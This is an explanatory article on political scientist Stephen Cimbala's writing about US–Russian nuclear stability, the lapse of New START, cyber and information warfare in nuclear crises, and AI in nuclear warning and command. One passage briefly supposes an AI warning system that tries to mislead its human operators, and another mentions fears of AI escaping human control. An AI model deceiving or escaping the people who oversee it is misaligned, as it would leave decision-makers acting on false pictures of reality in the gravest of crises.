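# Stephen Cimbala on US–Russian nuclear stability and new military technologies

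## Who is Stephen Cimbala, and what does he mean by nuclear stability?

Stephen J. Cimbala is an American political scientist who studies nuclear deterrence and arms control, especially between the United States and Russia. He teaches at Pennsylvania State University's Brandywine campus, outside Philadelphia. In much of his work, he examines whether the nuclear balance that the two countries reached during the Cold War can survive newer military technologies: cyber attack, artificial intelligence, missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and better missile defences. He argues that it can, but only if both governments keep their retaliatory forces safe and continue to negotiate. As of late 2026, they are not negotiating.

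### Career and writings

Cimbala earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1969 and came to Penn State's Brandywine campus in 1973 as its chief academic officer. He returned to teaching after eight years because he was losing touch with his field, he told Penn State for an article on his half-century there. By his own estimate, he has written at least 30 books and edited or contributed to another 25. He has also consulted for US government agencies and defence contractors, according to Penn State Brandywine's *Stephen Cimbala* page.

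His interest in technology goes back to at least the 1980s. The edited volumes that Penn State Brandywine lists for 1987 include one on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and another titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. *The New Nuclear Disorder*, which he finished after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, has separate chapters on cyber war and on crisis management in a digital age. In *War Games*, Cimbala (2017) argued that the United States and Russia had a continuing duty to pursue arms control: "if Washington and Moscow do not lead, nothing good will happen." He rejected a view he found common in Washington, that relations with Russia had become too bad for arms control to be possible or useful.

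He often writes with others, and the positions in these works vary with the co-author. Adam Lowther is a navy veteran who once directed the School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies at an Air Force base in New Mexico. He co-founded the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, where Cimbala is a senior fellow. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, is at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, Cimbala and Lowther (2024) urged NATO to match Russia with hypersonic weapons, new missile defences and "a full spectrum of nuclear capabilities". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year, Cimbala and Korb (2024) discussed minimum deterrence, the idea that a few hundred warheads are enough. One posture they describe keeps no forces on high alert in peacetime. The books Cimbala wrote alone are the best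 place to start for his own position.

Cimbala's fullest recent book on US–Russian nuclear stability is *The United States, Russia and Nuclear Peace* (2020). It begins with Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that, by some accounts, Soviet leaders feared was cover for a real attack. He then discusses New START, the treaty that then capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces, as well as missile defence, China and the arms race in Asia. One chapter covers the president's power over the use of American nuclear weapons and the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of what those weapons are for. In later chapters, he asks whether a nuclear war could stay limited, whether deterrence can coexist with cyber war, and how small an arsenal could safely become.

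Cimbala argues that the United States and Russia have a special responsibility to keep deterrence stable between themselves, prevent any accidental or deliberate use of nuclear weapons, and lead the effort to stop the weapons from spreading. He thinks these tasks are connected because other states are unlikely to hold back while the two largest nuclear powers are in an arms race. Punsara Amarasinghe, who reviewed Cimbala's book for the *Israel Journal of Foreign Affairs* in 2021, found that connection well founded and praised his treatment of an arms race among many powers.

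The book has weak spots. On Asia and the Middle East, Cimbala relies on standard ideas about deterrence and non-proliferation, which do little to explain why interest in nuclear weapons has risen again in several regions at once. In the opening chapter, he also sides with the historians who think 1983 brought the world close to war. The historian Simon Miles argued the opposite in an article published some months after the book, so Cimbala could hardly have answered it, but the chapter should be read with that dispute in mind.

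### Deterrence and stability

Deterring an attack means making the attacker expect to lose by it. A government can do this by punishment, threatening to retaliate, or by denial, making the attack unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment. Cimbala and Lowther point out in *Russo-American Strategic Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) that even a small number of warheads can do unprecedented damage, so a defence that stops most incoming warheads still fails to protect the country.

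The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate after being hit. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attacker would gain nothing by striking. If the attack would destroy all 1,000, the attacker might be tempted, and the side that fears such an attack would have a reason to fire early, before it loses the ability to fire at all. Deterrence therefore depends much less on the size of the arsenal than on how many warheads would survive an attack and whether anyone could still order their launch.

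This kind of attack, meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be launched, is called a first strike. First use is the broader term for any opening use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict, even a single small bomb on a battlefield.

People in the field use "strategic stability" loosely. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the New START talks, counted three broad senses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Cimbala's usage is close to the narrowest, in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build more of them (arms race stability).

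Crisis stability and arms race stability can change independently. A government that loses confidence in the survival of its missiles may give up riding out an attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed and answering with whatever is left. It may move instead to launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report incoming missiles. A false alarm could then start a war, so crisis stability has declined even though the government has built no new weapons. Conversely, two countries with well-protected submarines can add warheads for years, at great expense, without giving either one a reason to shoot first.

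Cimbala sets all this in what he calls the second nuclear age. The first roughly coincided with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow dominated nuclear policy and restrained their allies. The second has nine nuclear states, and a crisis may begin among the smaller ones. In *Crises in the Second Nuclear Age* (2017), Cimbala and Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, warned of "suction crises", regional conflicts that draw in larger nuclear powers. They imagined Russia responding in Ukraine or the Baltic states if the United States stepped up its operations in Syria. They doubted that government departments would cope well, because bureaucracies do only what they have rehearsed.

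That forecast has held up only in part. They named North Korea and Syria as likely places for the first such crisis, and in *War Games* Cimbala held that the main nuclear risks had moved outside Europe. Since 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly raised the possibility of nuclear use over Ukraine, a European war started by one of the two Cold War nuclear superpowers. Other writers now treat the second nuclear age as over. An Atlantic Council paper on NATO's nuclear deterrent equates it with the years after the Cold War, when great-power rivalry had faded. Cimbala's label still fits the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, but it fits the renewed US–Russian rivalry less well.

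### New START and its end

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over their nuclear arsenals at the end of the 1960s. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, recounts that the agreements of the 1970s limited launchers and missile defences but allowed the number of warheads to grow. Agreements from the 1980s onward also cut warheads, and New START was the last of these.

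The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side up to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed launchers (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers). Each could have up to 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed. The treaty counted every bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry, so the actual number of warheads could exceed 1,550. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, told Zubenko (2026) in *A New Strategic Reality* that the American force was close to 1,700 warheads by a more literal count.

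The treaty also let the two governments check on each other by exchanging data, reporting the status and location of their weapons, and sending inspectors to each other's bases. The inspections mattered most for counting warheads, because satellites can count silos and submarines but are poor at showing how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty did not cover several things, including missile defences, China's arsenal and shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than NATO.

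In an endorsement of Cimbala's 2020 book, Korb warned that New START would lapse in February 2021, ending the era of arms control, unless the two governments acted quickly. They extended the treaty for five years, but in February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The United States already considered Russia in violation of the inspection rules. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Cimbala and Lowther consider this effectively a withdrawal. That June the United States stopped sending notifications and data from its missile tests, and stopped hosting inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

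Cimbala and Lowther saw no immediate danger in the loss of inspections. They worried that in the longer run, without inspections, each side would plan for the worst it could imagine about the other. The loss was therefore mainly a threat to arms race stability.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, to leave time for talks. Washington gave no real response until 6 February 2026, the day after it expired, and then called for something broader that would include China. Kimball told Zubenko that the administration had been slow to assemble a negotiating team, that Trump disliked a treaty of Barack Obama's, and that many of Trump's advisers had long criticized it. Kimball described this as informed speculation, though American officials do state their concern about China openly.

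Kimball estimates that, with no limits in force, the United States could deploy several hundred more warheads within two to four years, conceivably a thousand or more, by refilling empty submarine tubes and adding warheads to its land-based missiles. He sees no need for this, but others in Washington do, because they argue that the country must now deter Russia and China together.

Talks have not resumed, although Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called this useful but far too little. He noted that the same countries had said as much in 2022 and have discussed nuclear matters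 in a five-power forum since 2010 without tangible results. Officials preparing the summit had reportedly discussed a commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear Arsenals* (2026). The day after the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that arms control dialogue would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

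### What new technologies change

In *War Games*, Cimbala traces nuclear instability to politics, "and therein, for better or worse, lie the remedies." He thinks technology makes a bad political relationship more dangerous, partly by reducing the time leaders have to decide, but does not cause instability by itself. Hypersonic weapons may leave leaders only a few minutes between the first report of a launch and the arrival of warheads. Cimbala and Lowther argue that leaders who fear losing their forces might then authorise a pre-emptive attack without waiting for proof that a war has begun. They present this as conceivable, reasoning from the speed of the weapons, and cite no crisis in which it has happened.

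A second strain is on leaders' ability to learn what the other side is doing in a crisis and to get their own orders through. Cimbala and Lowther expect that before any nuclear first strike on the United States, the attacker would try to confuse or delay the response with cyber attacks on early warning and on nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and networks that report an attack and carry launch orders). An intrusion could do harm even if nobody intended a war, because a government that finds its warning network failing cannot easily tell espionage from the opening of an attack.

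New technology also makes deterrence harder to calculate. During the Cold War a planner could estimate how many warheads would survive an attack and assume that nearly all of them would reach their targets. Hypersonic weapons make survival harder to estimate, and better missile defences make it less safe to assume that the surviving warheads would get through. Cimbala has tried to estimate how many would do so under various conditions. He finds that forces of New START size are generally adequate, though the number needed depends on whom one is trying to deter. Cimbala and Lowther concede in *The Future of Strategic Nuclear Arms Control* that there is no easy measure of "enough", because it depends on the intentions and biases of leaders in Moscow and Beijing. An American planner who misjudges those leaders may build too little to deter them, or so much that they feel obliged to build more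 too.

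## How could cyber attacks and information warfare make a nuclear crisis unmanageable?

Leaders in a nuclear crisis have very little time to find out what the other side is doing, decide how to respond and make themselves understood. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, Cimbala (2022) argues that attacks on information could disrupt each of these tasks, a concern he had already written about in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare* (1999). He uses "cyber war" and "information warfare" interchangeably, so his argument covers both malicious software in a military network and disinformation aimed at leaders or the public. These work in different ways, and there is much more evidence about disinformation than about attacks on nuclear networks.

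### What leaders need in a crisis

Cimbala says that managing a crisis requires clear communication, relief from time pressure, a face-saving exit for each side, and an accurate view of the other side's intentions and forces.

Communication has to work between the two governments and within each of them. Even if their aims differ, each government must receive enough of the other's signals intact to understand what it wants. If one side has planted malicious software in the other's networks and it alters messages during a crisis, a government that means to signal resolve may appear to be yielding. When its opponent presses on and meets unexpected resistance, the confrontation becomes much more dangerous. This can happen without anyone intending it. Cimbala (2018) notes in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* that software planted long before a crisis may activate unexpectedly or without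 its makers' full control.

Leaders could also lose touch with their own commanders. They may have authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under a few strict conditions. If communications fail, they may not learn that a commander thinks those conditions have been met. Cimbala gives the example of a Cold War missile submarine. If it had come under attack and heard nothing from Washington, its officers and crew might together have decided to launch. False data could also have disrupted the American war plan of the period, which relied on exact timing. Cimbala thinks this would have led to repeated strikes on the same targets and possibly strikes on friendly installations.

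People who believe they have run out of time take steps they would otherwise avoid. In July 1914, leaders in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg came to think that only prompt mobilisation and attack would save them from decisive losses, and their timetables gave them little chance to slow down. A crisis also makes warning less reliable, because warning crews are used to the routine behaviour of the other side's forces. When that behaviour changes, they are more likely both to miss an attack and to raise a false alarm. Cimbala expects a government that found false information in its command network to panic at the thought of losing its military options.

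He supports this by citing Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyber conflict, who wrote that there is time to manage a crisis when responding slowly does little harm, a temporary loss is tolerable and there is reason to give the other side the benefit of the doubt. By that test, a cyber attack on nuclear command has mixed effects. It could make delay look very harmful, but it is often unclear who carried out the attack, which is a reason to wait.

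Cimbala uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as his example of a face-saving exit. John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from allied territory, which allowed Nikita Khrushchev to withdraw his own missiles without public humiliation. Kennedy's circle took some days to see why Khrushchev needed this. Several advisers kept recommending an air strike and invasion throughout the thirteen days, and Cimbala thinks they might have prevailed if Kennedy had had less time or had not deliberately sought alternatives. Leaders whose networks are full of false or useless data would find it harder to think of a compromise, and their staffs would fall back on standard procedures. He considers forces that depend on launch on warning especially vulnerable, because they leave the least time to correct a mistake.

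Leaders also have to read the other side correctly. A government that raises its alert level wants to show that it is ready for the worst but does not intend to attack. This is hard to convey even when every channel works, and misreading it could be disastrous. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Cimbala quotes, reasoned that pre-emption could be the only rational motive for starting an all-out nuclear war, so it matters greatly what each side thinks the other believes.

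Cimbala's example of a near-misreading also comes from 1962, when an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace at the tensest point of the crisis and fighters from both countries took off. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken it for a bomber, or for reconnaissance ahead of an attack. The Soviets let American fighters escort it back to Alaska. No one has fully explained why the flight went ahead. Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, point out that neither government's control of its nuclear forces was under threat at that moment, which made it easier for Moscow to hold back.

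Before Cimbala published the 2018 version, reviewers asked why leaders would authorise cyber war during a crisis they want to end, when it would make more sense to save such attacks for a first strike. Cimbala conceded the logic but replied that a government might use cyber attacks to bargain for better terms, or for a better position if war came. Bracken has similarly suggested that an enemy might blind American reconnaissance to make Washington back down. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* gives this some support, finding that civilian leaders in particular tend to see cyber attacks as an effective way to send a message. It also warns that the ambiguity of such attacks can be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

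### Sabotaged missiles and smaller arsenals

The hardest case for Cimbala is "left-of-launch" interference, or sabotaging an opponent's missiles so that they fail before or during launch. The United States appears to have tried this on North Korea. A government with this ability may hope to limit the damage of a war or make the opponent doubt that an attack would work. But the opponent may conclude that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, and fire while it can. Cimbala and Lowther think such interference could justifiably count as missile defence, though critics might call it pre-emption. They write in their 2024 chapter that it is unknown whether the victim would back down or fire.

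Cimbala argues that a deterrent threat works only if the other side receives and believes it. Secret sabotage is therefore a poor deterrent, because a government that doesn't know about it has no reason to be deterred. If that government discovers the sabotage during a crisis, it may learn at that moment that its own deterrent is failing.

He also sees a paradox in arms reduction, which can leave nuclear forces more vulnerable to cyber attack. During the Cold War, each side had so many weapons that fairly simple systems for warning, command and retaliation were good enough. Tools for cyber attack were primitive then, and armed forces relied less on computers. Today's forces are smaller and more dependent on their networks. An intrusion that cut a government off from 100 warheads would remove 2 per cent of a force of 5,000, but a third of a force of 300. Cimbala therefore worries that countries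 with very small arsenals might be more willing to strike first, although he still thinks the reductions since the Cold War are a good thing.

The paradox is a stronger argument against very small forces than against forces of the size that New START allowed. It also assumes that extra warheads make up for a damaged network. That holds if an attack cuts off one base or one type of missile, but if it blocks all of the president's orders, 5,000 warheads are as useless as 300. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that earlier writers overlooked how a network's structure determines what a cyber attack on it can achieve.

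### Misread exercises and false alarms

Cimbala uses two later episodes to show how governments can misread harmless events. The first is Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons and which Soviet intelligence routinely watched. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, as NATO was beginning to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe. The Warsaw Pact responded with an unprecedented surge of intelligence collection and more reconnaissance flights. Cimbala relies heavily on a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board believed that Soviet leaders had seen a growing chance of an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that American intelligence had given too little weight to this fear.

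Simon Miles disputes this account. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that Pact observers followed the exercise calmly, and that the Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack was nowhere near operational. Cimbala did not mention this research in 2022, although it was already available. If Miles is right, Able Archer was not a near miss, but it still offers some support for Cimbala's more general point, because American officials were revising their view of Soviet fears seven years later.

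The other episode took place on 25 January 1995, when American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russia's warning system picked it up and senior officials received an alert. Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but waited until he had confirmation that no attack was under way. Cimbala's brief account cites a single book. The episode shows that a false alarm can reach a president even when relations are good, though good relations may have helped Yeltsin to wait. Cimbala fears that a leader in a worse crisis, with less trust in the warning network, would not wait.

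Information warfare could also make it harder to stop a war once someone has used a nuclear weapon. Each side would want to break into the other's networks to foresee and, if possible, obstruct its next nuclear strike, but would also need those networks to carry a believable message that it was willing to stop. Confusion over what had happened could make this worse, because a large conventional bomb that explodes underground can produce a seismic signal like that of a small nuclear explosion, and the target government may mistake the blast for the start of a wider attack. NATO would also have to hold its members together, even though the decision to use nuclear weapons would belong to Washington, London or Paris.

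### Russian nuclear threats as information warfare

Since 2022, a great deal of information warfare about nuclear weapons has taken place in public. Cimbala and Lowther call nuclear deterrence "at its core, an information operation" because it depends on shaping what an opponent expects to lose. They think Putin's use of disinformation makes his nuclear threats harder to interpret. In their 2023 article on arms control, they describe these threats as part of "cross-domain coercion", the scholar Dmitry Adamsky's term for Russia's combined use of nuclear, conventional and informational pressure.

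Cimbala and Lowther apply this to a June 2023 essay in which the Russian academic Sergei Karaganov called for lowering the threshold for nuclear use and being ready to strike pre-emptively. Several Russian experts publicly disagreed with him. Cimbala and Lowther suggest that officials may have prompted the essay so that the message would come from a seemingly independent scholar. This is possible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

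In his work with Korb, Cimbala has focused on the harm such threats do, including to Russia. In *Russia's Nuclear Threat Inflation*, published by Just Security in May 2022, they argued that repeated threats numb audiences and make nuclear brinkmanship seem like ordinary diplomacy. Other governments may copy the tactic if it appears to work, and states with nuclear-armed rivals may decide they need nuclear weapons of their own. Korb and Cimbala also feared that such talk would make chemical and biological weapons seem more acceptable. They wanted Russian officials to keep to their published doctrine, which at the time reserved nuclear weapons for retaliation against weapons of mass destruction and for invasions that threatened the state's survival.

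Other researchers support the view that Russia uses nuclear threats largely for their psychological effect. Chatham House described an unprecedented barrage of nuclear language in the six months after the invasion, from Putin down to state television and online trolls. Peace Research Center Prague's *Our work has been featured in Ukraine* reports on a chronology of nuclear signalling over the first three years of the war. The center's researchers found that Russia mostly tried to make escalation seem more likely and relied less on explicit threats. RealClearDefense (2026) describes a continuation of this pattern in November 2024, when Russia fired its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro after the United States agreed to supply long-range missiles, and ran a publicity campaign about the Oreshnik's power. American officials dismissed it as "not a gamechanger", roughly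 the numbing that Korb and Cimbala had predicted.

At least some of the danger was real. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk was more prominent in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces faced a devastating loss around Kherson, than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Blank (2022), in *Russian Nuclear Strategy in the Ukraine War*, considered it untenable to call the threats a bluff, because Putin had staked his regime's survival on the war. Even so, the governments involved avoided a direct war. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes how Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from helping Ukraine, while Joe Biden looked for ways to reduce that uncertainty and send help anyway. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that information warfare can accompany a nuclear crisis for years and make it more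 dangerous, but weaker evidence that it makes a crisis unmanageable.

### How good is the evidence?

None of Cimbala's historical cases involved a cyber attack. The Cuban crisis, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket show that leaders can misunderstand each other, and he infers that deliberate interference would make such misunderstandings worse. The inference is reasonable, but he does not measure how much worse, and perhaps nobody can. He quotes Bruce Blair, an authority on nuclear command, who wrote that there was no accepted method for calculating how a command system would perform in war. Cimbala and Lowther acknowledge that they can only speculate about the effects of a cyber attack in a nuclear crisis, because none has occurred. They also allow that shared vulnerability might deter nuclear powers from acting too aggressively.

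Attackers may also be unable to do what Cimbala fears. In a note to the 2022 article, he cites Libicki's caution that cyber weapons are "not necessarily easy to use effectively". An earlier version, *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia* (2016), quoted Blair's claim that investigators had found "glaring weaknesses" in the firewalls protecting American nuclear networks. One reviewer called this "patently false". Cimbala reported the objection in a note without settling it, and the 2022 article does not include the quotation. Outsiders have little way to tell who was right, because the weaknesses of nuclear networks are closely guarded secrets.

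*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) partly tests Cimbala's argument with a war game involving 580 players. Some teams had a way into the enemy's nuclear command network, some had a weakness in their own, and some had both or neither. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the panic that Cimbala expects. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who trusted their cyber weapons were more willing to attack the other side's nuclear forces. Players with vulnerable networks also tended to delegate or automate launch decisions, which fits his worry about commanders acting alone. These results are only suggestive, since players in a game know that nobody will die.

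Cimbala does not think failure is inevitable. In 2016 he wrote that people who understand human fallibility and know their history have "every chance for success", because people, not computers, remain in charge.

### Remedies

Cimbala wants political and military leaders to continually play war games in which cyber weapons affect the outcome of a crisis. The games can be simple if the players are as short of information and time as real leaders would be. But he warns that once the players start to explore what happens when the adversary is under the same kind of attack, other governments may suspect that the games are preparation for a real attack.

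More tentatively, he suggests an encrypted digital hotline between the American and Russian cyber commands. This could help if a third party impersonated either government during a crisis, a danger he raised in 2016. It would help less if one government were trying to deceive the other.

Cimbala doubts that cyber arms control would work, even if the governments trusted each other enough to attempt it. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but under a cyber agreement negotiators would have to certify that the hackers in their own countries were under control. Russia, China and other states use civilian hackers for national purposes, and activists join conflicts without any government's approval. A cyber attack that hurt ordinary citizens, whoever launched it, could put their government under overwhelming pressure to respond with military force.

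In June 2013 Barack Obama and Putin pledged to cooperate on cyber security. Three years later, hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and a persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed responsibility. Cimbala attributes the persona mainly to the FSB, Russia's security service, with some help from military intelligence, but in 2018 American prosecutors charged military intelligence officers. If it is this hard to establish which agency was behind a single operation, verifying a treaty that banned such operations would be even harder.

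## What does Cimbala say about artificial intelligence and nuclear decisions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of Cimbala's work on nuclear stability. He worries that people will rely on it too heavily to detect attacks and plan responses, and that adversaries will use it to deceive leaders or the public. Both worries extend his argument about cyber war, because in each case leaders act on false beliefs about what is happening.

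### What he has written

Cimbala edited *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* in 1987, when much of the field was working on expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. Most of today's systems learn from data instead. He still used the older term in 2022, writing of "AI or other expert systems", but his warning is about how people treat these machines, so it applies to both kinds.

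Cimbala and Korb published an article on AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023, soon after technology executives and researchers had called for a pause in AI development. *Artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the fear behind such calls, that AI might advance faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Cimbala and Korb thought it uncertain whether or when a "superintelligence" would emerge, but said that armed forces had to prepare in the meantime. The article sets out seven challenges in the changing relationship between people and machines.

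The remark about control is the closest he comes to discussing AI systems that pursue their own aims. His 2022 article and his 2023 and 2024 articles with Lowther do not discuss that possibility. He worries that people will trust machines too much or misuse them. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), a journal article, has a similar emphasis, setting aside the possibility of machines escaping human control to focus on a "more mundane" danger. Cimbala's omission limits his advice, because teaching officers to doubt a warning system may protect them from its errors but would help much less against a system that was trying to mislead them.

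Cimbala also sees benefits in AI. In 2022 he listed AI and image recognition among the tools that provide "invaluable intelligence during a crisis". A few years earlier, Lowther and Cimbala, in *Future Technology and Nuclear Deterrence*, suggested that AI could improve missile defence. Hundreds of drones might patrol in or near enemy airspace and attack missiles shortly after launch, and systems that learn for themselves might guide interceptors in space. They called this speculative. They do not discuss the drawback that a country with armed drones circling near its missiles would have good reason to fear for its second-strike capability.

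### Deferring to the machine

In a few lines from 2022, Cimbala warns that a government might hand nuclear warning, attack assessment and response to AI on the assumption that it is faster and more accurate than fallible people. He thinks this would tempt people to settle any conflict between human and machine judgement by "defaulting to technology", which could lead to an accidental nuclear war.

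Cimbala does not explain how the machine's error would lead to a launch, but other parts of the article suggest how it could. Officers with a few minutes to act have little chance to check a machine's finding. Even in ordinary organisations, people tend to take the first option that seems good enough, and Cimbala fears that in a nuclear crisis there may be no chance to try another. If a machine supplies both the warning and the recommended response, a president could approve an attack that no one has properly examined.

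Cimbala quotes Blair's objection to launch on warning, that rapid reaction "cuts short the learning time needed to match perception with reality". A faster computer may give leaders an extra minute or two, but it cannot make the next piece of evidence arrive sooner. Earlier, in 2016, Cimbala quoted the nuclear scholar Andrew Futter, who wanted governments to make nuclear weapons take longer to launch and to set more conditions for launching them.

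A false alarm in September 1983 shows what people can contribute. A Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more missiles than the system showed, and he reported a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust the system over his own judgement might have passed the warning on.

Lowther and Cimbala give an example of software that failed in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down British and American aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the algorithms that were supposed to tell friend from foe. Air defence crews had far less time than a president would, so the example is only a rough guide to how a nuclear warning system might fail.

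The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop" who must approve the machine's decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) questioned this safeguard in a commentary on *Artificial Escalation*, a fictional film in which people take part in each decision but defer to the machine and lose control. The film illustrates Cimbala's fear well, but it isn't evidence of how real officers would behave.

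In 2016, Cimbala reassured readers that people, not computers, remain in charge, though he also wanted leaders to keep a sense of proportion about technology and warned about those who were "besotted with technical hubris". His 2022 article reuses much of that text but omits the reassurance, and its conclusion contains a gloomier warning about AI. The warning describes how people could keep their formal authority while the machine made the real judgement, so it does not reverse his earlier position.

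His work with Lowther is more accepting of automation. In *Future Technology and Nuclear Deterrence*, they expected that defending weapons in space would require such quick decisions that governments would almost certainly delegate parts of "attack detection and characterization" to computers, which an adversary could exploit by tampering with the information. This is a forecast about space weapons, not a recommendation for nuclear command, but it accepts a kind of delegation that Cimbala warned against when he wrote alone.

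### Deepfakes and deception

In their 2023 article on arms control, Cimbala and Lowther predict that AI will provide better tools for military deception. They worry that a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording, could show a head of state declaring war or a general announcing victory and convince large audiences for a while. They argue that in a nuclear crisis, a state that is deceived by an adversary's intelligence services and misreads the adversary's intentions could escalate by mistake, which could lead to nuclear war.

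They say little about how a fake video would lead to a launch. A president has satellites, intelligence staff and direct lines to other governments, and would be unlikely to start a war over a clip on social media. A fake would be more dangerous if it seemed to confirm other evidence. For example, a video might show a Russian general ordering missile crews to prepare, while hackers have made the American warning network show unusual activity at Russian bases. Each would make the other more believable. A fake could also frighten the public into demanding a response, or lead a government to dismiss a genuine peace offer as another fake.

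Propagandists have already tried such fakes in the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 others broadcast a fake speech in Russian border regions in which Putin appeared to announce an invasion and martial law. Officials quickly denied both, and neither caused an escalation. These incidents support the claim that such fakes are possible, but they also show that a government can expose one quickly when its leader can appear in public and its communications work.

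Deception can also target machines. Lowther and Cimbala describe how Israel, when it attacked a Syrian nuclear facility in September 2007, broke into Syria's air defence network and fed it false data so that the radar screens showed no threat. The Syrian operators trusted their screens and had no reason to respond. An intruder in a nuclear warning network could likewise hide an attack or make it look as if one were under way.

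In their 2024 chapter on crisis management, which doesn't mention AI, Cimbala and Lowther consider deception more dangerous than destruction. Deferring to machines adds to the danger, because if officers have stopped checking what a warning system reports, an adversary only has to fool the system.

### The "dead hand" proposal

Lowther has argued for much more automation than Cimbala has. In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), written without Cimbala, Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options set in advance, and direct the nuclear forces to carry it out.

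The name recalls Perimeter, a Russian system for retaliating if an attack has killed or disabled the country's leaders. Lowther and Cimbala write that special rockets would fly over Russia and transmit launch codes to its missiles. An enemy therefore could not escape retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it.

The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in War on the Rocks, explained why such a device might deter an attack. The more automatic a response is, he reasoned, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". A machine would still retaliate after deterrence had failed, when a president might lose the will to do so. But an automatic system may also respond to a false alarm, with no one able to stop it. This risk is especially high for a system meant to cope with very short warning times, because it may have to act before any warhead has exploded.

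Cimbala and Lowther cite *America Needs a Dead Hand* in their joint articles of 2023 and 2024, but only on the shrinking time for decisions. In *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, they suggest that the only workable answer may be forces secure enough to survive a first strike. Leaders could then find out whether the attack was nuclear before responding, which is close to the opposite of a dead hand.

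In 2022 Cimbala also quoted a warning from Paul Davis, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, against automatic retaliation. Davis wrote that the Soviet Union had developed launch on warning and automatic response because it feared for its forces, and that such systems "could be the source of accidental war". The same passage appears in the 2024 chapter that Lowther co-wrote, though it is hard to reconcile with his 2019 proposal.

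### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Few people in the current debate want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took this as a sign of a growing international consensus. He thinks that only human leaders should authorise a launch.

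The agreement between Biden and Xi does little about the problem Cimbala raised. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, notes that it addressed the fear that leaders would let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. Cimbala's concern begins earlier, with the warning and assessment that a leader receives. A president could keep to the agreement and still approve whatever the machine recommended. Russia was also not a party to it. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, called the agreement a valuable first step but see much work still to do (Scharre and Depp, 2026).

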